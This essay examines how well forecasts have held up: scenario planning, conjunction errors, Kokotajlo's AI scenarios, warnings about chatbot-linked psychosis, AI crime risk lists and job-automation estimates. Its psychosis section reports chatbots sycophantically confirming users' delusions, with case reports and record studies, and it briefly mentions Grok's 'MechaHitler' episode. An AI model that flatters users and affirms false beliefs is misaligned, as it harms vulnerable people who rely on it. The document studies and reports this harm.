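Consultants often recommend scenarios to correct overconfidence, because a manager who has imagined several futures should be less certain about any one of them. The psychologist Philip Tetlock tested this on political experts and reported the results in *Expert Political Judgment* (2005). He had already found that "foxes", who draw on many ideas and readily change their minds, forecast better than "hedgehogs", who apply one big idea to everything. Foxes seemed well suited to considering other possibilities.

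In an exercise on the possible break-up of Canada, the experts' probabilities added up to 1.0 when the question was simple, according to Collins in *Tetlock's Expert Political Judgment*. Tetlock then divided the outcomes into detailed combinations of election results, referendum results, economic trouble and bad feeling between the two sides. The probabilities now added up to 1.58 on average, and the foxes' added up to 2.09. Only one of these outcomes could happen, so the total should still have been 1.0.

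Scaling the answers so that they add up to 100% does not necessarily correct them. Suppose, to simplify, that an expert begins with a 75% chance that Canada will stay together and a 25% chance that it will break up. She then considers four ways for it to break up and gives each 20%, while raising the chance that it stays together to 78%. The total is now 158%. Dividing each figure by 1.58 brings the total back to 100% but leaves the chance of a break-up at 51%, about twice her original estimate. If Canada stays together, her squared error rises from 0.06 to 0.26. When Tetlock had the experts adjust their figures this way, the foxes' accuracy fell to the hedgehogs' level.

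He ran a similar exercise on the Japanese economy. The economist Bryan Caplan wrote in Econlib (2006) that in both exercises experts raised their probabilities for events that then did not happen. The foxes who specialised in the subject were affected most, probably because they knew enough to make each possibility convincing. Hedgehogs dismissed most of the scenarios, so their forecasts suffered less.

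There were only two exercises, and Canada is a debatable case. Quebec voters rejected sovereignty by only about one percentage point in 1995, so an expert who had come to take a break-up more seriously may still have judged the risk correctly, even though it didn't happen. *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts*, a later work by Tetlock and colleagues, illustrates how much can depend on a single event. It covers forecasts made in 1988 and 1997 that looked up to 25 years ahead. The specialists' advantage over other forecasters would have been larger if Iran had acquired a nuclear weapon before 2022, and would have disappeared if there had been a nuclear war.

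The excess probabilities are harder to excuse, because they were inconsistent whatever happened to Canada. Tetlock and Lebow (2017) reported a similar problem with history in *Poking Counterfactual Holes in Covering Laws*. Imagining how past events might have gone differently helped some experts question their theories, but those who tried harder at it risked giving too much probability to too many alternatives.

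### Multiplying along a chain

The probability of a whole chain is the probability of the first step, multiplied by the probability of the second if the first happens, and so on. Imagine a story about self-driving cars in which every step has an 80% chance, provided that the earlier steps have happened:

| Step | Chance that the story has held so far |
|---|---|
| Most new cars drive themselves | 80% |
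| Commuters accept longer journeys | 64% |
| Many families move further out | 51% |
| Shops follow them | 41% |
| The old town centre loses most of its shops | 33% |

If a story has five steps, each 80% likely given the ones before it, the whole story has about a 33% chance of being true. A reader who agrees with every sentence should therefore still bet two to one against it. With ten such steps, the chance would be about 11%. Earlier experiments that Tversky and Kahneman cite found that people generally overestimate the probability of such combinations.

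The calculation assumes that each step has an 80% chance of happening given that the earlier steps have happened. If 80% is instead the chance of each step considered alone, the chance of all five could be anything from 0% to 80%. It would be 80% if the five steps always happened together or not at all.

The statistician Nate Silver made a mistake of this kind in August 2015, when he described six stages that Donald Trump would have to survive to win the Republican nomination. He gave Trump a 50% chance at each stage, which comes to 1.6%, and rounded this to 2%. Trump won the nomination. That alone does not prove the forecast wrong, since unlikely events happen, but the six figures were doubtful because a candidate who survives the first stage has shown that he is stronger than he looked. If Silver had kept 50% for the first stage and used 80% for each of the rest, he would have got 16%.

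Multiplying the probabilities of a forecast's steps can make the forecast seem either more or less likely than it is. Someone can make a forecast look absurd by dividing it into many steps, giving each a modest-sounding probability, and never raising the later probabilities to account for the earlier steps having happened.

### Outcomes with many routes

Even a correct calculation for one chain can understate the chance of its last event. The town centre in the example might also lose its shops because of online shopping, high rents, a recession, remote work, expensive parking or a new retail park. If each of these six causes independently has a 10% chance of emptying it, the chance that none does is 0.9⁶, or about 53%, so the chance that at least one does is about 47%.

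The 47% total also assumes that the six routes are independent. If they always occurred together, the total would be only 10%, and if no two could occur together, it would be 60%. A recession would probably make several of them more likely at once, and that correlation would bring the total below 47%.

People tend to overlook ways an event could happen if nobody has listed them. In 1978 Baruch Fischhoff, Paul Slovic and Sarah Lichtenstein showed people a diagram of reasons why a car might not start and asked how often each was responsible. People attributed 7.8% of failures to "all other problems". Others saw a diagram without several of the major causes. They should have attributed 46.8% to other problems to cover the missing causes, but attributed only 14%. Tversky and Kahneman similarly argue that people who think in scenarios judge a plan's success, which takes one sequence of likely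 steps, to be more likely than an equally probable failure that could happen in many unlikely ways.

The right calculation depends on the decision. A council deciding whether to prepare for empty shops needs to know the chance that the shops will close for any reason. A council considering limits on self-driving cars to protect its shops needs to know how likely the chain is, and whether the shops would survive without those cars. If the chain has a 33% chance of happening, and other causes would close the shops half the time when it doesn't, the total chance is 0.33 + 0.67 × 0.5, or about 66%. That risk justifies preparing for empty shops, but limiting self-driving cars may do little to prevent them.

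Both errors appear in the historical forecasts. Even if each of the four steps in Pinchot's argument about electricity had been 80% likely, the whole argument would have had a 41% chance, and he spoke with much more confidence than that. The forecasters of remote work made the opposite mistake if they reasoned only from oil prices and home terminals, since a pandemic could also lead people to work remotely. A careful judge would have rated remote work as more likely than their explanation for it.

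### What scenarios can contribute

Scenarios can still be useful for finding questions to forecast. Writing out a future in detail forces the writer to decide what people do all day, who pays and what the government does in response, which can raise questions that a list of inventions would not. This is one reason writers such as Kokotajlo use scenarios for AI. Tversky and Kahneman accepted that scenarios can stimulate the imagination, show that an outcome is feasible and help set limits on its probability, but they objected to using them as the main way of estimating that probability.

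The best-known success is from the oil company Shell, whose planners, led by Pierre Wack, described a sharp rise in oil prices before the 1973 crisis. Wack later wrote that this helped managers react faster than their competitors. But he was describing his own work, and companies whose scenarios proved irrelevant have less reason to write about them.

*Sequential and simultaneous multiple explanation* (Litchfield and Fan, 2007) notes that rigorous studies of scenario planning are scarce. It reports two experiments with an invented case in which a manager at a fast-food chain complains that her employees steal. People who had to think of more than one explanation gave more detailed alternatives and were more willing to gather information before acting, as supporters of scenarios promise. However, having several good explanations also made some people feel that they needed no more data. The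 experiments measured what people wanted to do next, not whether they solved the problem any better.

Paul Schoemaker, who has studied and taught scenario planning, argued in 1993 that the conjunction fallacy can make scenarios useful against overconfidence. A detailed story seems more likely than it should, so it may persuade managers to consider a future they would otherwise ignore. This could help people who are too sure of one future, as Tetlock's hedgehogs were, but Tetlock's results suggest that it does more harm than good for people who already take many possibilities seriously.

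### Remedies and how much they help

Small changes of wording can greatly reduce the conjunction fallacy. Tversky and Kahneman asked students what percentage of men in a health survey had had a heart attack, and what percentage were over 55 and had had one. They then tried other versions of the question:

| Version | Share who put the combination higher |
|---|---|
| Percentages | 65% |
| Percentages, after first estimating how many men were over 55 | 31% |
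| Numbers out of 100 men | 25% |
| Numbers out of 100, after first estimating how many were over 55 | 11% |

Training in statistics also helped. Among advanced students who had taken at least one statistics course, 28% made the error on the original version. The psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer argued that many such biases disappear when questions use frequencies instead of probabilities. Collins examines this claim in *Gigerenzer versus Kahneman and Tversky*. The table partly supports it, because the error became much rarer when students were counting men, but a quarter of them still made the error.

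A forecaster could borrow this method by asking how many of 100 similar towns would lose their shops, and in how many of those self-driving cars would be the cause. The second number cannot exceed the first. Nobody seems to have tested whether this improves forecasts of indirect effects. It only makes the two estimates consistent with each other, so both could still be far too high.

Looking for reasons against one's own view has also helped people judge how confident to be. Earlier research had found that people were wrong about 20% of the time when they said they were absolutely certain, and that they would bet money on those answers. Koriat, Lichtenstein and Fischhoff (1980) asked people to write down reasons before stating how confident they were. Writing a reason why the chosen answer might be wrong made their confidence more realistic, but writing a reason in its favour did not, presumably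 because they had already thought of the favourable reasons.

In *Multiple Explanation*, Hirt and Markman (1995) measured the benefit of explaining a second possibility. They gave students information about two firefighters, one successful and one not, and asked whether people who take risks make better firefighters. Students answered on a scale from 1 (a strong negative relationship) to 13 (a strong positive one), where 7 meant no relationship. Those who explained nothing averaged 8.2. Those who first explained why risk-takers might be worse averaged 5.9, and those who explained why they might be better averaged 10.1. Students who explained two possibilities averaged between 8.2 and 8.9, whichever two they explained.

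The second explanation therefore removed almost all the effect of the first, but it only returned the students to the belief they would have held anyway, which was still wrong. Each firefighter had given two risky and two cautious answers, so the information contained no relationship and the best answer was 7. A further experiment by Hirt and Markman showed that the alternative also had to be plausible, so a forecaster who balances a cascade story with an obviously silly one will probably gain little.

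Base rates, or how often something has happened in similar cases, can correct the starting belief. Collins reports that Tetlock's experts did worse than simple rules that predicted more of whatever had happened recently. Averaging forecasts also helped, because extreme answers cancelled out. The hedgehogs' average forecast was more accurate than 95% of individual hedgehogs, and the foxes' average was more accurate than about 70% of individual foxes.

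The strongest test of training took place in a forecasting tournament that an American intelligence research agency funded from 2011 to 2015. Mellers et al. (2014) randomly assigned forecasters to training, so the trained group did not start out more motivated or able. The lessons took less than an hour a year. Collins explains in *Better forecasting* that some forecasters learned to reason about probabilities, while others learned to build scenarios by examining assumptions and imagining the best and worst cases. The probability training taught people to look for base rates and average several estimates. Welton Chang and colleagues calculated in 2016 that training of this kind improved Brier scores by 6–11% over the four years.

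The improvement is modest, though good for an hour of training. It would improve a forecaster's Brier score from 0.25 to between 0.22 and 0.235. The training combined several lessons, so the result does not show how much of the gain came from base rates. Most of the questions were about political events within about a year, for which forecasters could often find similar cases.

Similar cases are harder to find for the indirect effects of a new technology, but the three science-fiction writers' 35% success rate in predicting the economy and culture is a rough starting point. Someone who reads a persuasive account of what a new machine will do to cities could start with a probability near 35%, then ask whether any evidence besides the quality of the story supports a higher estimate.

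## Scenarios and expert warnings about AI's social effects

Much of Daniel Kokotajlo's essay "What 2026 Looks Like" came true, although it is the kind of detailed story that the experiments on judgement give reason to distrust. Kokotajlo published it in August 2021, more than a year before ChatGPT appeared. He later worked at OpenAI and then founded a forecasting group, the AI Futures Project.

### A story written one year at a time

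Kokotajlo started from the technology of 2021 and wrote down what seemed most likely for 2022. He then assumed this had happened and did the same for 2023, and so on to 2026. In *Before he wrote AI 2027, he predicted the world in 2026* (Collier, 2026), an interview about the results, he says he asked at each stage what the obvious next step was. Developers could take a model that predicted text well and retrain it to write text, which would give them a chatbot. The chatbot could then write notes to itself while working out an answer, and later several copies could check one another's work. AI companies took roughly these steps in this order, though Kokotajlo says he was lucky to get the years right.

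In 2025 a reader picked out the essay's claims about 2022 to 2024 and graded them on the scale that Arb had used for Asimov, Clarke and Heinlein. The reader judged 7 of 9 claims fully correct for 2022, 5 of 10 for 2023 and 7 of 16 for 2024, or 19 in all. The yearly figures also include 9 mixed and 7 wrong, for a total of 35 claims, but the published totals list 8 mixed and 6 wrong, for a total of 33. The share judged fully correct is therefore 54% or 58%. Accuracy fell each year, as one would expect when each year of a story rests on guesses about the year before, although forecasts usually get worse with distance anyway.

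The reader graded the claims in about an hour, mostly by intuition, so the figures are rough. The reader had the impression that the specific technical claims had done better than the broad social ones. Wise found the same pattern in predictions from 1890 to 1940, but nobody has scored these technical and social claims separately.

The table compares some of Kokotajlo's main forecasts with what happened:

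| Forecast | What happened |
|---|---|
| In 2023, AI revenue is high enough to repay training costs within about a year | OpenAI was earning about $2 billion a year by the end of 2023, and training a leading model cost upwards of $100 million |
| The United States and China clash over chip restrictions in 2024 | The clash began in 2022 |
| The chip shortage eases in 2024 as new factories open | The factories were late and the shortage got worse |
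| Hundreds of millions of people talk regularly to chatbots in 2026 | ChatGPT alone had about 800 million weekly users in late 2025 |
| AI assistants finally become useful in 2026 | They did |
| AI propaganda and censorship help divide the internet into separate systems by 2026 | They did not |

Most of the successful forecasts were about what AI could do or how many people would use it. The forecast of chip restrictions is an exception, because it concerned a government's reaction to the technology. Kokotajlo also predicted that safety researchers would set up artificial situations in which a model could gain by treachery, get confusing results and argue about what they meant. This happened often in 2025. Both forecasts depended on fairly small groups of people whose aims he understood well, and he had less to go on for predicting how millions of voters would behave.

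Writing the story also raised a question he had not considered. Once chatbots were common, people would ask them whether they had feelings, and companies would have to decide how the chatbots should answer. He expected companies to begin with flat denials and then move to more interesting answers because customers would prefer them. Companies did begin with denials, and some later moved away from them, but he now thinks he gave too much weight to what customers wanted.

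Kokotajlo accepts that a complete story is much less likely to be true than a few carefully chosen claims. His essay also has the same selection bias as Wells's book, since people graded it after it had begun to look prophetic. Nobody has collected and graded the other stories about AI that people wrote in 2021.

### The missing wave of propaganda

Kokotajlo's largest error about social effects was predicting a chain of events that would divide people's technology along political and religious lines. He expected political campaigns and governments to use AI to work out which messages changed people's minds, and companies to use it to censor what they disliked. People who objected would leave for services run by their own side. By 2026, Western liberals and conservatives would be using entirely separate sets of technology, and one religious coalition would have built its own internet.

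The early steps partly happened, but the last one did not. Elon Musk bought Twitter, and conservatives and liberals each gained a few smaller networks, but many left-wing users stayed on Musk's site. Kokotajlo told Collier that his propaganda forecast was basically wrong. He also thinks he slightly underestimated how widely people would use AI.

Kokotajlo used to explain the miss by saying that governments, companies and parties had been slower to misuse AI than he feared, but he is no longer sure. He now suspects that he misjudged the politics. In 2021 many technology companies seemed to be moderating posts from a left-wing point of view. He assumed that this would continue, that AI would make it more effective and that conservatives would leave in response. Instead, a change of government and of fashion ended the trend, which was only a few years old, and some of the companies began to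 support Donald Trump.

Collier also suggests a technical reason. Developers have found it hard to build a chatbot with strongly partisan opinions, because models trained on similar texts end up with similar views. Kokotajlo replies that a competent propagandist would give a chatbot only a slight bias, which outsiders would not notice.

That reply also makes the forecast difficult to score. Kokotajlo says he has "huge error bars" on the size of the effect, which could be as large as he predicted or close to nothing. The people who run networks of fake accounts do not publish their results, and the platforms keep most of their data private. His doubt is reasonable for propaganda, but it does not excuse the forecast of a divided internet, because liberals and conservatives visibly still use many of the same services.

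Kobi Hackenburg and colleagues reported in 2025 that, among nearly 77,000 British adults, chatbots instructed to persuade could move political opinions by several points on a 100-point scale. But the researchers paid the participants to take part. A campaign would first have to get voters to talk to its chatbot, and the experiment does not show how often it could.

### The 2025 chapters of AI 2027

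In April 2025 Kokotajlo and several colleagues published *AI 2027*, a scenario that uses the same method and ends with AI far more capable than people. They marked their own early predictions in AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* (2026) and estimated that the measurable quantities had moved at about 65% of the pace in the story. Most of those quantities describe computing power and test scores. The story's claims about 2025 include only a few on how people and markets would respond:

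| Forecast for 2025 | The forecasters' own finding |
|---|---|
| AI agents that order food or add up expenses struggle to win many users | Correct |
| Companies find uses for agents even though they are unreliable | Broadly correct |
| The leading company earns $18 billion a year | OpenAI reached about $20 billion |
| The leading company is worth $500 billion by June | OpenAI was worth that much in October |
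| Chatbots cause no more unprompted scandals as extreme as those of 2023 and 2024 | Unclear, because Musk's chatbot Grok called itself "MechaHitler", partly at users' prompting |

This record is good, but it was easy to achieve. The forecasters were predicting less than nine months ahead, and an agent that few people used was already on sale when they wrote. Revenue also measures adoption, not its effects. The grading stops before the later chapters, which contain harder social forecasts, such as a protest against AI by 10,000 people in Washington in late 2026, and forecasts about jobs.

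### A psychiatrist's warning

Søren Dinesen Østergaard, a psychiatrist at Aarhus University in Denmark, made a much narrower forecast in an August 2023 editorial. He warned that chatbots might feed delusions (false beliefs held whatever the evidence) in people prone to psychosis. He knew of no confirmed cases. In Aarhus University's *Professor sees urgent need for research on AI chatbots*, he says he had tried the chatbots and had a "gut feeling" that they could be risky for such people.

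Østergaard originally argued that talking to a chatbot feels like talking to a person even though the user knows it is a machine, and that this conflict might disturb someone already vulnerable. According to *The Parallel Consultation*, a review of how patients use chatbots, he also thought that chatbots' complexity left room for paranoid explanations. Dolan (2025), in *ChatGPT psychosis?*, reports a further worry that a chatbot would confirm a user's far-fetched ideas. By 2025 Østergaard considered this last problem, which AI researchers call sycophancy, the most likely cause. Companies train chatbots partly on people's ratings of their answers, and people tend to give higher ratings to answers that agree with them.

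*Artificial intelligence (AI) psychosis* (Olisaeloka, Nunez and colleagues, 2026) describes how the process might work. Someone begins by using a chatbot for ordinary tasks, comes to trust it and starts to confide in it. The chatbot supports an odd idea, sometimes with invented facts, and the user returns with a stronger version, which the chatbot also supports. Long sessions also leave the user with less sleep and less time with people who might disagree.

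Cases resembling the forecast soon appeared. One of the imaginary patients in Østergaard's editorial had stayed up all night with a chatbot, devised a plan to save the planet from carbon emissions and e-mailed it to Al Gore. In the spring of 2025, a Danish student with no history of mental illness became convinced that he could predict the stock market and so protect Europe from American tariffs, and he contacted several politicians. He had given ChatGPT about 200 pages of his diary, and its replies had encouraged him for weeks. He spent several days in a psychiatric ward and later recovered.

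*You're Not Crazy* (Pierre, Gaeta and colleagues, 2025) reports on a 26-year-old American woman who came to believe she could communicate with her dead brother. In her chat log, ChatGPT reassured her that she was not crazy. She had also been sleeping badly and taking a prescribed stimulant, either of which can contribute to psychosis.

Individual cases of psychosis among chatbot users are weak evidence that chatbots cause it, because so many people use them. Roughly 25 people in every 100,000 develop a psychotic disorder each year. If ChatGPT's 800 million weekly users were typical, about 200,000 of them would develop one each year even if the chatbot had no effect. Journalists could find many striking stories by coincidence alone. The chat logs are more informative than the timing of the illness because they show a chatbot encouraging specific delusions, but they cannot show whether the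 person would have become ill without it.

### Searching patients' records

Østergaard's team then looked for the problem in the psychiatric records of one Danish region. They searched 10.7 million clinical notes on 53,974 patients for "chatbot", "ChatGPT" and 20 likely misspellings, and found 181 notes on 126 patients. Two researchers read the notes and decided that chatbot use might have harmed 38 of these patients. The harm mainly involved delusions in 11 patients, suicidal thoughts or self-harm in six and eating disorders in five. Another 32 patients seemed to be using chatbots in helpful ways, such as for company or to understand their symptoms.

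A team at Vanderbilt University Medical Center in Tennessee carried out a similar search, which Psychiatric News' *AI Psychosis More Common in Patients in Their First Episode* (2026) summarises. The two studies found similar rates:

| | Central Denmark | Vanderbilt |
|---|---|---|
| Period | September 2022 to June 2025 | December 2022 to April 2026 |
| Patients | 53,974 | 215,712 |
| Cases of delusions or psychosis linked to chatbot use | 11 | 28 |
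| Cases per 10,000 patients | 2.0 | 1.3 |

Neither rate measures how common the problem is among chatbot users, or even among psychiatric patients. Doctors did not routinely ask about chatbots, and the Danish search would have missed a note that mentioned only "AI" or another company's product. The student who tried to save Europe from tariffs mentioned ChatGPT when he arrived at hospital, but nobody followed up. Its role became clear only months later, after he read a newspaper article about similar cases and contacted the journalist.

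For these reasons, Østergaard calls the 38 patients "the tip of the iceberg" in Aarhus University's *New research*. He may be right, but the records cannot show how much they leave out. He also accepts that notes about harm from chatbots increased partly because staff became more aware of the technology, so the increase does not show how fast the problem grew.

The Danish study provides even weaker evidence about cause, as its researchers acknowledge. It had no comparison group of similar patients who did not use chatbots. The illness may also lead to the heavy use, because people who are becoming psychotic may turn to a chatbot when they are frightened and want answers. Olisaeloka and colleagues consider this equally plausible, and add that the chatbot could then make the illness worse. The Danish team also counted patients whose delusions were about a chatbot. Patients have had delusions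 about radio and television for generations, so some of these people might otherwise have had delusions about something else.

The Vanderbilt team dealt with part of this problem by separating the 28 patients whose psychosis it linked to chatbots from another 28 who had delusions about AI but no recorded use of a chatbot. In the linked group, 61% were having their first episode, compared with 29% in the other group. The team judged that the chatbot had made existing symptoms worse in 64% of the linked cases and had rarely started new ones. *Characterizing artificial intelligence (AI) psychosis in a large academic medical setting*, the preprint of the study, mentions another 17 patients with psychosis whose conversations with AI seemed neutral.

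Of the 28 linked cases, 24 came after OpenAI released GPT-4o, an unusually sycophantic model, in May 2024. That fits Østergaard's later explanation, but about 16 would have come after the release if the cases had been spread evenly over the study period, and far more people were using chatbots by then.

Clinicians disagree about how many such patients they see. The Vanderbilt team began its study because patients with delusions about AI seemed to be arriving more often. John Torous, a psychiatrist at Harvard Medical School, says in Harvard Gazette's *What to make of AI psychosis* (2026) that he expected a wave of patients after reading the news, but that it never came.

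Experiments could help to settle the question of cause. Elaine Shen and colleagues tested the first link in the proposed chain, how chatbots reply to messages typical of psychosis. Psychiatric News reported the main result under the headline *ChatGPT Unwittingly Reinforces Users’ Psychotic Ideations*. Østergaard has proposed trials that vary how readily a chatbot agrees with its user. Because trying to make patients worse would be unethical, researchers could give some patients a less agreeable chatbot than the one they already use and see whether those patients do better.

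Østergaard's warning was a good forecast of a kind of harm. Like Yandell Henderson on leaded petrol, he was a specialist who described how the harm would happen before most people noticed it. But he said only that chatbots could have this effect, so even a few cases would prove him right, and he gave no number to check. He has also helped to write up much of the Danish evidence. He says he is quite certain that chatbots can trigger delusions, but that his opinion matters less than a proper test.

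### What the early lists of risks got right

Many other early warnings about AI came in long lists. *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2018), by Miles Brundage and 25 co-authors, covered attacks on computers, physical attacks and political manipulation over roughly the next five years. In *AI-enabled future crime* (2020), by Matthew Caldwell and colleagues at University College London, about 30 people from universities, government and business rated 20 possible crimes. *Ethical and social risks of harm from Language Models* (2021), by Laura Weidinger and colleagues, most of them at the AI company DeepMind, described 21 risks.

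Caldwell's list is the easiest to check because it is ranked. The table gives a rough judgement of the six crimes in the list's highest group.

| Crime | By 2026 |
|---|---|
| Fake audio or video of a real person | Common in fraud |
| Phishing messages written for each victim | Common |
| Fake news written by AI | Common, but with little sign of large effects |
| Large-scale blackmail | Some cases, mostly using stolen data |
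| Disrupting systems that AI controls | Mostly demonstrations by researchers |
| Driverless vehicles as weapons | No well-known attack |

Some forecasts in the lower groups also came true. Caldwell's participants put cyberattacks by learning systems in the middle group, and by late 2026 security agencies were reporting a marked rise in attacks by people using AI agents. Most of these attackers used familiar methods but worked faster and more cheaply. The lowest group included fake reviews, which became common, and small burglar robots that would enter through letterboxes or cat flaps, which did not. Participants rated how worrying each crime would be, not just how likely, so they could reasonably rank fake reviews low while expecting many of them.

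Brundage and his co-authors were also right about tailored phishing, automated searches for software flaws and convincing fake video. Automated hacking became a serious problem only in 2025 and 2026, a few years later than they allowed for. They described a scenario in which a cleaning robot carries a bomb into a finance ministry, but nothing like it seems to have happened.

All three lists included political disinformation, which was also the subject of Kokotajlo's main error about social effects. By 2026 foreign influence campaigns were using chatbots to write posts, forge documents and invent journalists. A few of their false claims spread far enough that officials had to deny them, but many of the AI-written comments attracted hardly any attention. The forecasters were therefore right that propagandists would use AI, but they seem to have overestimated how much it would help. Felix Simon,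 Sacha Altay and Hugo Mercier argued in 2023 that such fears were exaggerated because false stories were already plentiful and most people took little notice of them. If so, making such stories easier to write would not help propagandists much.

The agreement among so many forecasters about propaganda is weaker evidence than it looks, because they were all writing soon after the 2016 American election, when Russian interference was constantly in the news. They may have agreed mainly because they had the same recent example in mind.

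Caldwell's list of 20 crimes had no separate item for fake sexual images of real people. Yet in 2019 the research firm Deeptrace had found that 96% of the deepfake videos it counted online were pornographic, almost all of them made without the consent of the women they showed. Sharing such images was not yet a specific offence in England, which may be why the participants did not think of it as a crime. Weidinger's list of 21 risks did not include students handing in essays written by a chatbot, although schools were complaining about this within weeks of ChatGPT's release. It included the risk that people might treat a chatbot as human and trust it too much, which is close to Østergaard's concern, but it had no item for delusions.

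A long list of risks will almost always contain some successes. If a list has 20 unrelated risks, each with a 20% chance of happening, four will happen on average, and the chance that at least one does is about 99%. People who later praise the list will naturally quote the ones that happened. List-makers also include things that have already started. In 2019, a year before Caldwell's article, criminals reportedly imitated an executive's voice to steal €220,000 from a British energy company. In a shorter 2022 version of their list, Weidinger and her colleagues separated observed risks from anticipated ones, which makes it much easier to see what they were forecasting.

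Lists can still help a government avoid surprises, since they cover more possible effects than a single story does. But a government cannot tell which items to spend money on from a list of things that merely "could" happen. If the forecasters had given each item a probability and a date, readers could have calculated a Brier score and found out whether the ranking was useful.

### Brainstorming about AI's effects

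Companies now use structured brainstorming to produce such lists for individual products. Govers, Šćepanović and Quercia (2026) note in *When and How AI Should Assist Brainstorming for AI Impact Assessment* that commercial risk-assessment tools already include the futures wheel, and that the European Commission has used one of these tools. The EU's AI Act requires companies to assess the risks of some AI systems.

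Govers and his colleagues considered 30 published methods and chose the futures wheel and empathy mapping. In empathy mapping, a team picks someone the system would affect and writes down what that person would see, hear, think and feel. They ran ten workshops with 54 people, some with help from AI and some without. The teams considered a chatbot companion and a system for deciding who receives a donated kidney. AI improved the quality of the teams' ideas about the companion but made little difference for the kidney system, perhaps because that task needed more specialist knowledge.

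Their measures of quality included how plausible and how unusual the ideas were, so a team could score well with a convincing story that turned out to be false. In the futures wheel, as Govers and colleagues describe it, a team adds an effect only if every member agrees that it is plausible. That rule keeps out silly ideas, but it may also keep out surprising effects that later happen. A team in 2022 might well have rejected the idea that a chatbot would convince a student that he could defend Europe against tariffs.

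Nobody seems to have checked which of the effects identified in such workshops occurred. Companies usually keep their assessments private, and most are too recent to judge. Researchers could instead study older, public statements from NeurIPS, one of the largest AI conferences. In 2020 it required every paper to include a statement of its possible effects on society, and it accepted about 1,900 papers. A panel could score a random sample of these statements to measure how often researchers foresee the effects of their own work, but no such study seems to exist.

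## Predicting which jobs AI would change

Governments count the people in each occupation every year, so forecasts about jobs are easier to check than most warnings about AI. The best-known forecast, *The Future of Employment* (Frey and Osborne, 2013), put 47% of American workers, about 65 million people, in occupations at high risk of "computerisation".

### Where the 47% comes from

Carl Benedikt Frey and Michael Osborne, an economist and a machine-learning researcher at Oxford, worked in four steps:

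1. With other machine-learning researchers, they chose the 70 occupations they felt surest about and judged whether computers could do every task in each, given enough data. They answered yes for 37, including taxi drivers and accountants, and no for 33, including doctors and waiters.
2. They described each occupation by nine characteristics from O\*NET, a US government database of what workers do.
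3. They trained a classifier, a program that learns from labelled examples, to reproduce the 70 answers from the nine characteristics. It then gave a probability of computerisation to each of 702 occupations.
4. They called a probability of 70% or more "high risk" and added up the people who worked in those occupations in 2010.

The nine characteristics stood for three things that they thought machines would go on doing badly:

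| Assumed limit of machines | Job characteristics |
|---|---|
| Perception and manipulation | Finger dexterity, manual dexterity, working in cramped spaces |
| Creative intelligence | Originality, knowledge of fine arts |
| Social intelligence | Social perceptiveness, negotiation, persuasion, caring for others |

They tested the classifier by training it on half of the 70 occupations and having it predict their labels for the other half, and repeated this a hundred times. Given one occupation they had marked yes and one they had marked no, it gave the higher probability to the one marked yes about 89% of the time. The classifier could therefore imitate their judgement, but the test didn't check whether that judgement was correct.

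In *Behind the headline number*, Coelli and Borland (2019) doubt some of those judgements. Frey and Osborne's group marked accountants as fully automatable, although the government's list of an accountant's tasks includes interviewing workers and advising managers. The classifier also gave higher probabilities of automation to jobs that need nimble hands, although the theory was that this need makes jobs harder to automate.

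The headline figure also depends heavily on the last step, the choice of cut-off for high risk. Coelli and Borland calculate that a cut-off of 50% would have put 64% of workers at high risk, and a cut-off of 90% only 31%. Hotel maids and other cleaners, whom the researchers had marked by hand as not automatable, still came out at 69%, just below the high-risk group.

### A forecast without a date

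Frey and Osborne estimated that 47% of jobs could become technically possible to automate "over some unspecified number of years, perhaps a decade or two". They left out wages, the price of machines, regulation and any new jobs, and said they were not trying to estimate how many jobs would actually be lost.

However, readers had some reason to take the figure as a forecast of job losses. In the same paper, Frey and Osborne wrote that high-probability occupations were "likely to be substituted by computer capital relatively soon". They also suggested reading the probabilities as a rough timeline, with a first wave of automation followed by a slowdown.

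Frey and Osborne's estimate has no date, so it is almost impossible to refute. They accepted that nobody can tell whether an occupation is computerisable until somebody has computerised it, so an occupation that survives to 2033 may still be computerised later. A weaker test is still possible, because employment should have grown more slowly in the riskier occupations than in the others if the probabilities measured something real.

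### Three comparisons with employment

Coelli and Borland found that employment in occupations rated at high risk of automation grew by about 7% between 2013 and 2018, compared with about 11% in the rest. The estimated probabilities of automation accounted for only about 2% of the differences in growth between occupations. Personal care aides were in the high-risk group, but their number nearly doubled, to over two million.

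An older and simpler method did better. Since 2003, economists had sorted jobs by whether the work is routine and whether it is mental or manual. Routine mental work, such as clerical and sales jobs, grew by about 1% over the five years, while the other three groups grew by 11–12%. Once Coelli and Borland had accounted for these categories, Frey and Osborne's probabilities, which came from a classifier, added no detectable information.

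ITIF's *Oops*, a 2022 post from an American technology think tank, extended the comparison to the end of 2021 and found a correlation of about 0.26 in magnitude between risk and job loss. Risk would therefore account for about 7% of the differences in job loss between occupations. Employment of insurance underwriters, rated among the most at risk, had grown by 16.4%, while employment of recreational therapists, rated the least at risk, had fallen by 8.9%. ITIF gave no details of its calculation, and it overstated the 2013 paper's claim by describing it as a prediction that 47% of jobs would be lost. But like Coelli and Borland, it found a weak relationship.

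The latest comparison is *Rethinking Automation Risk* (Broady, Dunson and Barr, 2026), a working paper from the Federal Reserve Bank of Chicago. Between 2019 and 2024, employment fell by an average of 3% in high-risk occupations and 6% in moderate-risk ones, and rose by 8% in low-risk ones. The high-risk group seems to have done better than the moderate one only because it includes fashion models, whose number rose by 131%. Without them, average employment in the high-risk group would also have fallen by about 6%.

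This looks like a better result for Frey and Osborne, but the sample is small and unusual. Broady and colleagues used 70 occupations from the two ends of a ranking based on how people use Microsoft's Copilot chatbot, so most of the common jobs are missing. They also gave every occupation equal weight, whether it employed thousands of people or millions. The period includes the pandemic, which cut employment in many jobs for reasons unrelated to computers.

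### Which limits gave way

Frey and Osborne knew that assumptions about what machines cannot do tend to be proved wrong. They cited a 2004 book in which the economists Frank Levy and Richard Murnane doubted that anyone could write the rules for a left turn across traffic. Six years later, Google announced that it had self-driving cars.

Their own assumption that computers were unlikely to take over highly creative occupations in the coming decades lasted about as long. They had reasoned that nobody could state human creative values clearly enough to program them. Language models avoided this problem by learning from examples of what people had written. In a 2024 experiment that Broady and colleagues cite, people rated ChatGPT's jokes at least as funny as jokes written by people. Software development has changed more. Spotify said in February 2026 that its best developers had written no code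 since December because AI now wrote it for them.

The 2013 paper is also inconsistent about software. Frey and Osborne wrote that the work of software engineers might soon be largely computerisable, and they expected algorithms eventually to program better than people. That was a better forecast than their model's, which gave application developers a 4.2% probability of computerisation, close to the 3.8% for writers and 4.7% for mathematicians. The model used only the nine characteristics, and originality strongly lowered an occupation's estimated probability.

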